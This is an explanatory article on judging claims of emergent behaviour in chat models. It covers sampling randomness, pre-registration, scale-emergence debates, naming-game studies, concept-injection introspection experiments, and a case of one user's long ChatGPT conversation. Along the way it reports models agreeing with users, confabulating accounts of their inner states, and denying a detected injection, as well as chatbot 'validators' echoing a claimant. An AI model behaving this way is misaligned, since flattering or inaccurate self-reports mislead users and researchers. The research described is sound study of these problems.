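# Pre-registration, replication protocols and standards of evidence for claims about emergent behaviour in commercial chat models

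## Commercial chat models and how claims about them are tested

A commercial chat model is a language model that people use through a company's app or programming interface, together with the instructions, memory, tools and filters the company adds. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Heavy users sometimes report that one of these models has developed a behaviour nobody designed.

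In a typical report, a woman has talked to the same chatbot almost daily for six months, partly about cryptic crosswords. At first it was very bad at them. Now it solves most of her clues, but when she tries one of the same clues in a new chat, the answer is wrong. She concludes that the long conversation has given the chatbot an ability that the ordinary product lacks, and she posts the best exchanges online as proof. She is claiming that the ability emerged through use, though researchers also use "emergence" for abilities that appear as models grow larger. She may well have noticed something real, but that depends on what differs between her two chats and how much the answers would have varied anyway.

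### How a chat product produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Its input, called the context, is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The function computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds that token to the end of the context and runs the function again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

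A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Take only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, so repeated replies look more alike. Each draw also changes the context for all later draws, and two replies to the same prompt can therefore begin with the same sentence and arrive at opposite answers.

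OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* describes generated text as non-deterministic. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, adds that the randomness settings can affect whether a model refuses a request as well as what it writes. Testers cannot always reduce the randomness. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature setting, according to the company's *Changelog*.

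This already weakens the crossword evidence. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of clue 60% of the time in any chat, old or new. If a user tries each clue once in each chat, the old chat will succeed and the new one fail on about one clue in four (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%), even though the two are equally good. A user who remembers those clues and forgets the others will think the old chat is better.

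An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, but this training goes into later versions that other customers also receive, so it cannot explain why two chats with the same model on the same afternoon differ. If six months of talk made a difference, it must have done so through the context. This is quite possible, because half a year of worked clues and corrections amounts to a large set of examples, and language models often do better at a task when given examples. The woman would then be right that her long chat outperforms a fresh one, but the underlying model would not have changed.

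### The model and the product around it

The company behind a chat app begins each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions and background facts, so users never interact with the model alone. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the prompts in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, which supply current information, such as the names of Anthropic's latest models, and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises these prompts periodically. For current models, it publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. Someone who turns on web search partway through an experiment therefore changes the instructions as well as the tools, and cannot look up the new instructions.

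Stored memory is more directly relevant to the crossword claim. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what the product can draw on when memory is on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance written by the user), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The list depends on the plan and the region. A new chat on the woman's own account may therefore have material from her six months of chatting in its context, which would make the two chats more alike than she thinks. If the new chat also started to solve clues, she might conclude that the ability had spread, but a stored note on how she likes to take a clue apart could have the same effect.

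Deleting an old conversation does not reliably remove its influence on later chats, because a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. ChatGPT offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. This is a much better comparison than an ordinary new chat, though OpenAI may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

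Tools let a chat product do things its model cannot do alone. If a chatbot finds the answer to a published crossword clue through a web search, solving the clue is not evidence that the model has a new skill. Filters screen messages and replies and can block some of them. Products also contain software that routes each request, and the company decides which models each customer can use. When OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, for example, eligible paid plans received it, while free and logged-out users did not. Someone who tries the same clue on a free account may therefore be testing a different model.

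Instead of using the app, testers can use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive the reply. The tester writes the system prompt, supplies the earlier turns and names the model. Anthropic's updates to the system prompts of its apps do not apply to its API. The API therefore gives testers much more control than the app, but not complete control. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its weights stay the same, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

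The API gives testers more control, but its results apply to the model under the tester's instructions, and the app that a subscriber uses may behave differently. A bare API call cannot refute a claim about an app with six months of memory, because it tests the model without the app or its memory. A striking conversation in the app is likewise weak evidence about the model underneath.

### Versions, records and repeat tests

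Anyone who wants to check the crossword claim first has to know which model wrote the answers. "GPT-4" is too vague, and Vaccaro asks researchers to give an exact identifier such as gpt-4-0125-preview. That identifier and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 both refer to snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model. Newer Claude versions are also fixed, though their names no longer include a date. An alias is a name whose underlying model the provider can change. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users. OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026, so tests run under that name in September and in November used different versions.

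The next requirement is a raw log, a complete and unedited record of inputs, outputs, settings and times. For the crosswords, it would contain every clue the woman typed in, including the failures, and everything else the model received. Her posted highlights fall well short of that, as does a shared link to an entire ChatGPT conversation, because the link omits the list of memories and files that ChatGPT can show the user as sources for a reply.

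A second person can use the log to reproduce or replicate the result. Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original materials to recover the reported result. For example, a stranger could reproduce the woman's result by checking her saved answers against the published solutions and arriving at the same score. Replication means collecting new outputs to test the same claim. The stranger would have to recreate the two conditions, give the model the clues again and score the new answers. Reproduction catches arithmetic slips and wrong answer keys, but it cannot reveal that the original result was due to chance, because it uses the same answers.

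The Open Science Collaboration did both replication and reproduction for its 2015 paper, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Its 270 contributing authors replicated 100 published psychology studies with new data, and an analyst from outside each replication team then reproduced that team's analysis. Usage varies between fields, and the paper's title uses "reproducibility" for what the definitions above call replication.

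### False positives and the 5% threshold

Suppose the woman sets up a fairer test. She gives ten new clues to both chats, and a friend who does not know which answer came from which chat picks the better answer each time. If the chats are equally good, each pick is a coin toss, and the long conversation will still win eight or more of the ten about 5.5% of the time and nine or more about 1.1% of the time.

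Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Under that rule, eight wins narrowly miss the threshold and nine pass. A false positive is a significant result with no real effect behind it. The 5% threshold limits these errors but does not eliminate them. In a hundred tests of abilities that do not exist, about five will come out significant.

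The chance of a false positive grows with the number of testers. If twenty users each run one test at the 5% level for an ability the model doesn't have, the chance that at least one of them gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A user who gets one can report it sincerely, and the others will probably not think their results worth posting.

A significant result can have less than a 50% chance of being true, even when every tester follows the 5% threshold. People often mistakenly take the threshold to mean that the chance is 95%. For example, if only 50 of 1,000 claims about chatbots are true and tests detect 40 of them, chance will also produce about 47 significant results among the 950 false claims. About 47 of the 87 significant results are then wrong. This share is higher when the claims are less plausible to begin with.

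The opposite error is a false negative, in which a test misses a real effect, and small tests are prone to it. If the long conversation really gave the better answer to 70% of clues, a test with ten clues and a pass mark of nine would miss this about 85% of the time. So failing the ten-clue test would not show that the woman was wrong, either.

All these percentages assume that the tester settled the details of the test before seeing the answers. Suppose instead that the long conversation wins six out of ten, and the woman decides the clues were unrepresentative, tries another ten, and then asks her friend to judge "insight" instead of correctness. Each change may be defensible by itself, but together they create several chances to pass by luck. They raise the false positive rate above 5% by an amount that readers can't work out from the final result.

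Pre-registration, the standard remedy, is a time-stamped public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the data are collected. Before starting, the woman could post a page on a public registry that fixes the clues, the two chats, the method of judging and the pass mark. The University of Manchester's *What is pre-registration?* notes that researchers sometimes embargo the plan for a period. Readers still need to be able to compare the plan with the published result eventually and see what changed.

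A registered plan also lets readers distinguish exploratory from confirmatory analysis. An exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses, as the woman did informally when she scrolled back through six months of chat and noticed that the crosswords had been going better. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, as the ten new clues would if she had registered the test. Most discoveries start with exploration, and there is nothing improper about it. It is a mistake, though, to present the conversation that suggested an idea as a test of that idea, since the conversation was bound to fit it.

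### Where pre-registration came from

Pre-registration comes from medicine, where selective reporting was clearly harmful. A drug company that ran several trials and published only the favourable ones could make a useless or harmful drug look effective, and a doctor reading the journals could not know that the other trials existed. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, in 2000, but registration remained largely voluntary and registries held only a small proportion of trials.

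Two events in 2004 changed this. New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had withheld results suggesting that certain antidepressants might be harmful. In September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) proposed comprehensive registration to counter what it called "selective awareness" of trials, and all 11 of its member journals adopted the rule. ICMJE (2005) restated that, for any trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, the journals would consider a paper only if the investigators had registered the trial before the first patient enrolled. Researchers who might want to publish in a leading journal now had a strong reason to register. According to Vaccaro, ClinicalTrials.gov now holds more than half a million entries.

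Registering a trial did not always mean registering its analysis, and psychologists later put more weight on registering the analysis. They were concerned more with the many small choices open to a researcher who already has the data than with hidden studies alone. The Open Science Collaboration tested how far published findings could be trusted by repeating studies from articles that three leading journals had published in 2008. Its teams obtained the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review each plan, and registered the plan publicly before running the study. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect size fell from 0.403 to 0.197, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

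The fall from 97% to 36% is hard to explain unless the journals had been publishing a favourable selection of what researchers found, because the replications were designed to have a high chance of detecting the original effects. The other 64% of the findings are not necessarily false, since a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters.

The project's own plans show that some psychologists were registering studies before 2015. The practice has since spread, and OSF Registries, a free service that many of them use, now hosts more than 100,000 public registrations. Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This would be expected if registration curbs selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

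## What it can mean to call a behaviour emergent

The word "emergent" has two meanings in discussions of language models. In the scale sense, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. In the interaction sense, a behaviour is emergent if it arises during use without anyone having designed it, as the woman with the crosswords believes her chatbot's did. Testing a claim in the scale sense requires comparing different models, which one person talking to one chatbot cannot do. The two senses are easy to confuse. If the provider moved her chat to a more capable model in the third month, an ability that came with the new model would look to her like one that grew out of the conversation.

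### Abilities that appear in larger models

The scale sense of "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper adds that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. The review *Emergence* (2025) quotes the paper's description of the typical case, in which models score no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it.

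Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer, and a test gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. Six models of increasing size might then score as follows:

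| Model | Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 (largest) | 98% | 81.7% |

Accuracy per token rises in almost even steps. On a test of 50 questions, however, the two smallest models would most likely get nothing right, so a graph of whole-answer accuracy would stay flat and then climb steeply. A researcher who looked only at that graph would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

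This argument undermines the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but the largest model in the table still answers most of the questions and the smallest still fails.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting training text, fell below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures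 jumping together in small models. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested. On the evidence so far, neither side is right about every task, so a claim of a sudden jump needs checking against a continuous measure of the same task. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one.

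### Five claims about behaviour that arises in use

Someone who says that a behaviour emerged in conversation may be making any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | In the crossword case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model produced this output | The chatbot solved a very hard clue last Tuesday | The raw log of the exchange |
| Rate: the behaviour occurs this often | It solves 80% of her clues | Every attempt, or a random sample, with the failures included |
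| Cause: a named condition produces it | Six months of shared clues raised the rate | Repeated trials with and without the condition, and everything else equal |
| Persistence and generalisation: it lasts and extends to new cases | It will still do better next month, and on other newspapers' clues | Later tests with new material, preferably by other people |
| Mechanism or inner state: the behaviour reveals what is going on inside | The model has formed a concept of how clue-setters think | Tests on which rival mechanisms predict different results, and usually measurements inside the model |

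One brilliant answer is weak evidence of the success rate, since it could come from a model that solves 5% of such clues or 95% of them. Even a well-measured rate doesn't identify a cause. If the model solves 80% of the clues in the long chat, it may solve 80% in a fresh chat as well. A careful comparison could show that it does better in the long chat, but only for that chat, that set of clues and that week. The advantage might vanish if the chat grew too long for its early exchanges to fit in the context, or if the clues came from a setter with a different style.

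Mechanism is the hardest to establish because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The long chat might do better because its worked examples show the model a useful procedure, or because the woman has learned to phrase her questions in a way that hints at the answer. Collecting more correct answers cannot decide between these explanations, since both predict them. One test would be to have a stranger type new clues into the same chat. If the advantage came from the woman's hints, it should shrink.

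Users often go straight from the weakest claim to the strongest. If a chatbot writes "I have started to think like a setter", the log proves that it produced the sentence, but not that the sentence accurately describes the model.

"Emergent" also implies that nobody designed the behaviour. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, because they see little of a company's training data and only some of its instructions. Even if nobody designed the behaviour, its emergence may not mean much. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) calls emergence "cheap" and gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to four simple rules. Moving shapes called gliders appear, although the rules have no objective. The paper accepts that groups of language models also show emergence, and raises the question of what follows from it.

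### Rival explanations

Anyone who claims that a conversation produced a new behaviour has at least six more ordinary explanations to exclude:

- Text already in the context. The model may be following examples, corrections or opinions from earlier in the chat, or from a document the user pasted in.
- Stored memory. A note from an old chat may be shaping the new one.
- Role-play the user invited. After an hour of writing a story about a machine that wakes up, a chatbot will tend to produce replies that fit the story.
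- Agreement with the user. Chat models tend to go along with what a user appears to believe, so "You've changed, haven't you?" is likely to get a yes.
- Training data. The model may be reproducing a pattern from the books, papers and web pages in its training set.
- A product update. The company may have changed the model, its instructions or its tools between the two conversations.

Several of these can operate at once, and a long, friendly conversation about a chatbot's inner life could easily involve the first four. Comparison conditions can control for most of them. Training data is the hardest to control for, because a tester can turn off memory or open a fresh chat but cannot remove anything from a finished model. That problem is central to the best-documented dispute about emergence in the interaction sense.

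### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether a group of language models could settle on a shared convention with nobody in charge. They used the naming game, which researchers had already played with human volunteers. In the standard version there were 24 agents, each a copy of the same model with a record of its own last five rounds. At each step the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every step so no letter could benefit from coming first.

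All four models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, converged on a single letter. The groups also developed preferences that individual agents did not show at the start. Given only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third interaction they chose M about 56% of the time, and M became the favoured convention. In a further experiment, the researchers added agents that always used a rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the established convention, depending on the model and the letter.

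Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first was that the simulation code cut an agent's list of names down to the last match, which made further matches on that name more likely and convergence trivial. The second and more important was data leakage. The models' training data probably included research on such games, so the agents might be reproducing published results, and their choices would look the same either way.

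Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, to see whether they recognised it. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that the whole group would converge, though many did.

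*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game. It argues that the rule helps a pair to agree, but different pairs can agree on different letters, and an agent rigidly repeating its first successful letter would hinder agreement across the group. The researchers also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population. Every answer was one opponent, which makes it less likely that the models were reproducing a known result about populations. Leakage also does not readily explain why a group would abandon a settled letter under pressure from a minority, or why different models favour different letters.

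Questioning the models cannot settle this. A model that can name a game when asked may not use that information when it plays, and a model that describes a two-player game may still have learned useful habits from its training data. The two explanations are also compatible. In the early rounds that Flint Ashery and colleagues analysed for Llama 3.1, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. The models could have learned those habits in training, while the order in which agents met helped determine which letter they settled on.

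A later experiment shows how easily researchers can get the mechanism wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with twelve small open-weight models. Six reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the scoring rule could detect one. In the five of these with complete records, the agents had matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one.

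But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models still converged, but they needed between 75 and 129 interactions. They appeared to share a preference for one name and to do some negotiating, which the fixed list had hidden. The original naming-game study had avoided this problem by shuffling its lists. Bin Tareaf's models were much smaller than those behind commercial products, and the shuffled test used few runs, so the result is better evidence about method than about Claude or ChatGPT.

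There is good evidence that conventions often form in these groups and that interactions between the agents affect which one the group adopts. How much of the agents' behaviour comes from their training data is still unknown.

### Anthropic's introspection study

Users often report that a chatbot has described its own thoughts or feelings. Conversation alone cannot show whether the description is accurate. The training data contain many people's descriptions of their thoughts, and a model can produce similar sentences without any access to what is happening inside it. Researchers call an invented account of this kind a confabulation.

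Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* got around the problem by creating an inner state whose content the experimenters already knew. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This left a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents the concept of bread. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, added *v* to its activations during a new conversation, and asked whether it detected one. If *h* stands for the original activations at one layer, the altered ones are

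*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded on about 20% of trials. The company's production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so chance does not plausibly explain the successes. To check whether injection simply makes a model say yes, the researchers also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

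The 20% success rate applies to the best layer and injection strength the researchers found. They used only a few prompts, and nothing like concept injection happens in ordinary use. They set four criteria for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, do so by an internal route, and draw on an internal representation of the state as a state. They did not directly show that the model met the last criterion. When Opus 4.1 added that an injected thought felt intense or emotional, they treated the detail as a possible confabulation.

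The researchers also tried a prompt closer to what users type, asking Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. A chatbot may therefore answer yes to this question even when it has nothing unusual to report.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, because it requires access to the model's activations. Other teams have used models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for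 Llama.

Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with best rates of about 14% and 13%. The word "apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. They argue that correct answers come from the injection itself, which pushes the model towards talking about the concept.

In their controls, at one setting where detection worked well, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16%. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at that setting, so a tendency to say yes could explain part of the effect but not all of it.

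*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. Its authors include Anthropic staff and fellows, so they are not fully independent. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported injections about as often when there were none (42%) as when there was one (about 40%). In another model, which had published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference appeared with training on pairs of better and worse replies. The team traced detection to internal features that respond to a disturbance and suppress other features that normally produce a "no". They also found that models confabulated when the prompt asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state, which is direct evidence for role-play as a rival explanation.

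Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even reliable detection would not establish introspection in the strong sense. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but no one altered its activations. Four models with public weights often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models therefore seem to respond to anything unusual, including an unusual prompt. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection.

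A model's denial is weak evidence too. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs in models' internal probabilities that they had detected an injection, even when they replied that there was none.

A user who asks a chatbot about its feelings has nothing like the injected concept to check the reply against. A full transcript shows that the model wrote the words, and repeating the question in new chats could show how often it does so, but neither would show that the words describe anything inside the model.

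## Transcripts, withheld logs and excerpts chosen by one author

Few people who read about a surprising chatbot see the complete conversation. They usually see an evidence insert, which is an excerpt, summary or exhibit that the claimant chose and put in a report, or pasted into another chatbot, instead of the raw log. An authentic insert proves that the model produced those words once, but most claims about emergent behaviour need much more evidence than that.

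### What goes missing between the log and the excerpt

Suppose the woman with the crosswords posts a screenshot in which the chatbot solves a hard clue and explains the wordplay. Even if the screenshot is genuine, a reader cannot tell how many replies she searched to find it, or how many clues the chatbot got wrong that week. Earlier messages might contain a hint, and web search might have been on. She may have asked for the reply four times and kept the fourth. If she trimmed it, she may have made a hedged guess look like a confident solution.

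Readers need the failed attempts to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and the earlier context and settings to work out its cause. Undisclosed edits are worse than omitting any of these, because they cast doubt on whether the output occurred at all.

The best-known edited transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), reads like a single interview with LaMDA, a conversational language model built by Google. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, and a collaborator assembled it from nine conversations held on two days in March 2022. They shortened the text, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, marking the reworded questions "[edited]". They kept LaMDA's replies word for word, but sometimes joined several into one when they had typed "continue" or "go on" between them.

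Lemoine also reported that LaMDA's personas could vary between conversations. Merging the conversations hides that variation, so readers see one consistent character who describes a fear of being turned off. In an edited question near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether this was true, and LaMDA replied, "Absolutely."

Lemoine documented his editing better than most claimants do. In the version for colleagues, he described the changes, linked to the full conversations and gave the hours when they should appear in Google's logs. The chat interface didn't show which model had answered, so he suggested a colleague who could find out. His introductory note to the version that e-flux published in June 2022 was less complete, covering the joined sessions and edited questions but not the changes of order or the joined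 replies.

### How often a rare reply turns up in a long log

The main case below involves a conversation of about two million words. If a prompt and its reply average 400 words together, that is 5,000 replies. Suppose one striking type of reply occurs by chance once in every 1,000. The probability that it appears at least once in the conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 99.3%

and the user should expect to see it about five times. The table gives the same probability for other rates and lengths.

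| How often the reply occurs by chance | In 100 replies | In 1,000 replies | In 5,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |

Users rarely decide in advance what would impress them, which makes them even more likely to find something that does. If any of 20 types of reply would impress a user, and each type occurs once in 10,000 replies, then about one reply in 500 will be impressive. A conversation of 5,000 replies would contain about ten such replies, and the chance of it containing none is less than 0.01%.

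The formula assumes that replies are independent, but replies in the same chat are not. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so one remarkable answer can lead to several more like it. Five similar excerpts from one afternoon's chat are therefore weaker evidence than five from separate chats in different months.

A user can publish the best five replies without changing a word, and the excerpts would look the same whether they were chosen from six replies or 5,000. Readers can learn how many there were only from the log or an honest count taken from it.

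### What a hash or timestamp proves

A claimant who expects to be doubted may publish a hash of the log. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the claimant publishes the hash in March and the file in June, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed since March. A timestamp from an independent service can also show that the file existed by a certain date.

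Neither shows that the file was complete or genuine in March. She could have deleted every failed clue or written the whole conversation in a text editor before hashing the file, and the hash would still match.

A hash is more useful the earlier the claimant makes it. One made after she has chosen her best excerpts shows only that those excerpts haven't changed since. If she hashes the whole log every evening, starting before anything remarkable has happened, she cannot later remove the bad days without detection. She could still keep two conversations going and reveal only the better one.

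Establishing a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has held it since, requires evidence from someone other than the claimant. This can come from the provider's logs or from recording software that a third party runs during the conversation. Google's logs, for example, could have provided it for Lemoine's colleagues.

### A conversation of two million words

Two posts by one author raise nearly all of these problems. He submitted both to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. LessWrong rejected the first under a rule against case studies of this kind and the second under a rule against text written with a language model.

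In the first post, from November 2025, he described using what he called a single ChatGPT-4 instance for more than 500 days during litigation over a relative's estate, which ended in a favourable settlement. He reported that the chatbot had developed emergent abilities, including a detailed understanding of him and strategic skill that carried over to unrelated subjects. He wrote that seven other chatbots had confirmed this. By the second post, *Emergence Thresholds in Persistent LLM Interactions* (2026), the conversation had lasted 743 days, there were nine chatbot "validators", and the evidence consisted of 21 exhibits.

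The author presents his exhibits as evidence inserts. One in the first post contains "key excerpts" from a reply, and another gives a summary. He withheld the full conversation because of privacy and the legal protection of work prepared for litigation. He offered to share sanitised excerpts with qualified researchers under confidentiality agreements, but these would have the same selection problem because he would choose them. He also said he had kept timestamped logs and a chain of custody, which is a record of who has held the evidence. Even if both are in order, readers cannot learn from them what the unpublished replies were like.

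Without the log, readers cannot settle even simple facts. The second post dates the 743 days from about March 2023 to November 2025, but that period is more than 940 days long. One sentence attributes a disclosure about OpenAI's design to Microsoft's Copilot, and another attributes it to the "legacy system", the post's usual name for the ChatGPT conversation. These may be ordinary slips in a long document, and a raw log would probably resolve them in minutes.

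### The pasted history

The most important passage in the second post is a technical note in which the author explained that the model kept nothing between sessions and that each prompt began with a fresh context. The apparent continuity came from the user, who pasted in the relevant history, documents, earlier decisions and emotional background every time.

When the author asked the chatbot to check on his morale, it recommended his usual hiking trail and a cutoff time for espresso. His first post treated this as evidence of emergent understanding, because neither detail was in the prompt. But if he had pasted such details in earlier in the session, the chatbot only had to reuse them. The post also lists memory beyond the context window among the emergent behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with the later note.

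The note also weakens the comparison with other chatbots. According to the first post, fresh chats responded to news of the settlement with brief congratulations and an offer of help, while the long conversation produced a page about the filings, the judge and the late nights. The fresh chats apparently had none of that history. A fair comparison would require pasting the same material into a new chat. If the new chat wrote an equally personal reply, the two years would have mattered only because they produced the text.

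If no memory is stored, the effect must lie in the context, and anyone who has that text can copy it into a new chat. The author instead concluded that the lack of stored memory makes the behaviour more significant, because it arose purely from sustained prompting.

The wording of the prompts also matters. For one exhibit, the author asked for proof that the chatbot was "more than a tool, a spark of emergent intelligence". The chatbot responded with a legal framework called SPARK. He counted the name as an unprompted invention, although his prompt contained the word. Readers can see this only because he published the prompt, and many people who make such claims don't publish theirs.

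### Chatbots as validators

Both posts rely heavily on the verdicts of other chatbots. The author argued that competing companies have no reason to praise a rival's product, and that seven systems were extremely unlikely to agree by mistake.

This would be a strong argument if the validators were independent. Suppose a chatbot shown an ordinary transcript wrongly calls it emergent 30% of the time. Nine independent chatbots would all make that mistake about once in 50,000 attempts (0.3^9). But if one persuasive account misleads them all, the chance that all nine wrongly agree could be close to 30%, and nine validators would then be little better evidence than one.

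In this case, the validators all relied on the claimant for their evidence. For the first post, he told them how long the conversation was, relayed the chatbot's declaration that it had developed an emergent capability, and gave examples of its behaviour. If he left out failures, none of the validators saw them. The companies' incentives are irrelevant, since a company does not review what its chatbot writes to one user about a rival.

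The published evaluation by Meta's Llama 4 shows that the validators also depended on one another. It dismisses the possibility that the author picked the best examples, partly because other validators had confirmed the behaviour. It also relies on a low failure rate "per [RESEARCHER]'s description", and uses a phrase that it credits to Google's Gemini. Yet according to the post, the validators had no information about each other's tests. Three of the nine also came from the same family of models as the chatbot they were evaluating, since two were versions of ChatGPT and the author described Copilot as running on OpenAI's models.

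He did try to make the process adversarial by inviting the chatbots to look for ordinary explanations and letting some of them design tests. Copilot's test was a prompt for the chatbot in the long conversation. In it, Copilot told the chatbot that people had found it more strategic and emotionally attuned than standard ChatGPT, and asked how its reasoning had changed. Copilot allowed it to reply that it couldn't introspect, but told it to avoid generic disclaimers. The chatbot described its progress from the first months to the eighteenth, and Copilot accepted the description as a sign of genuine reflection, although Copilot had no record of the first months to check it against.

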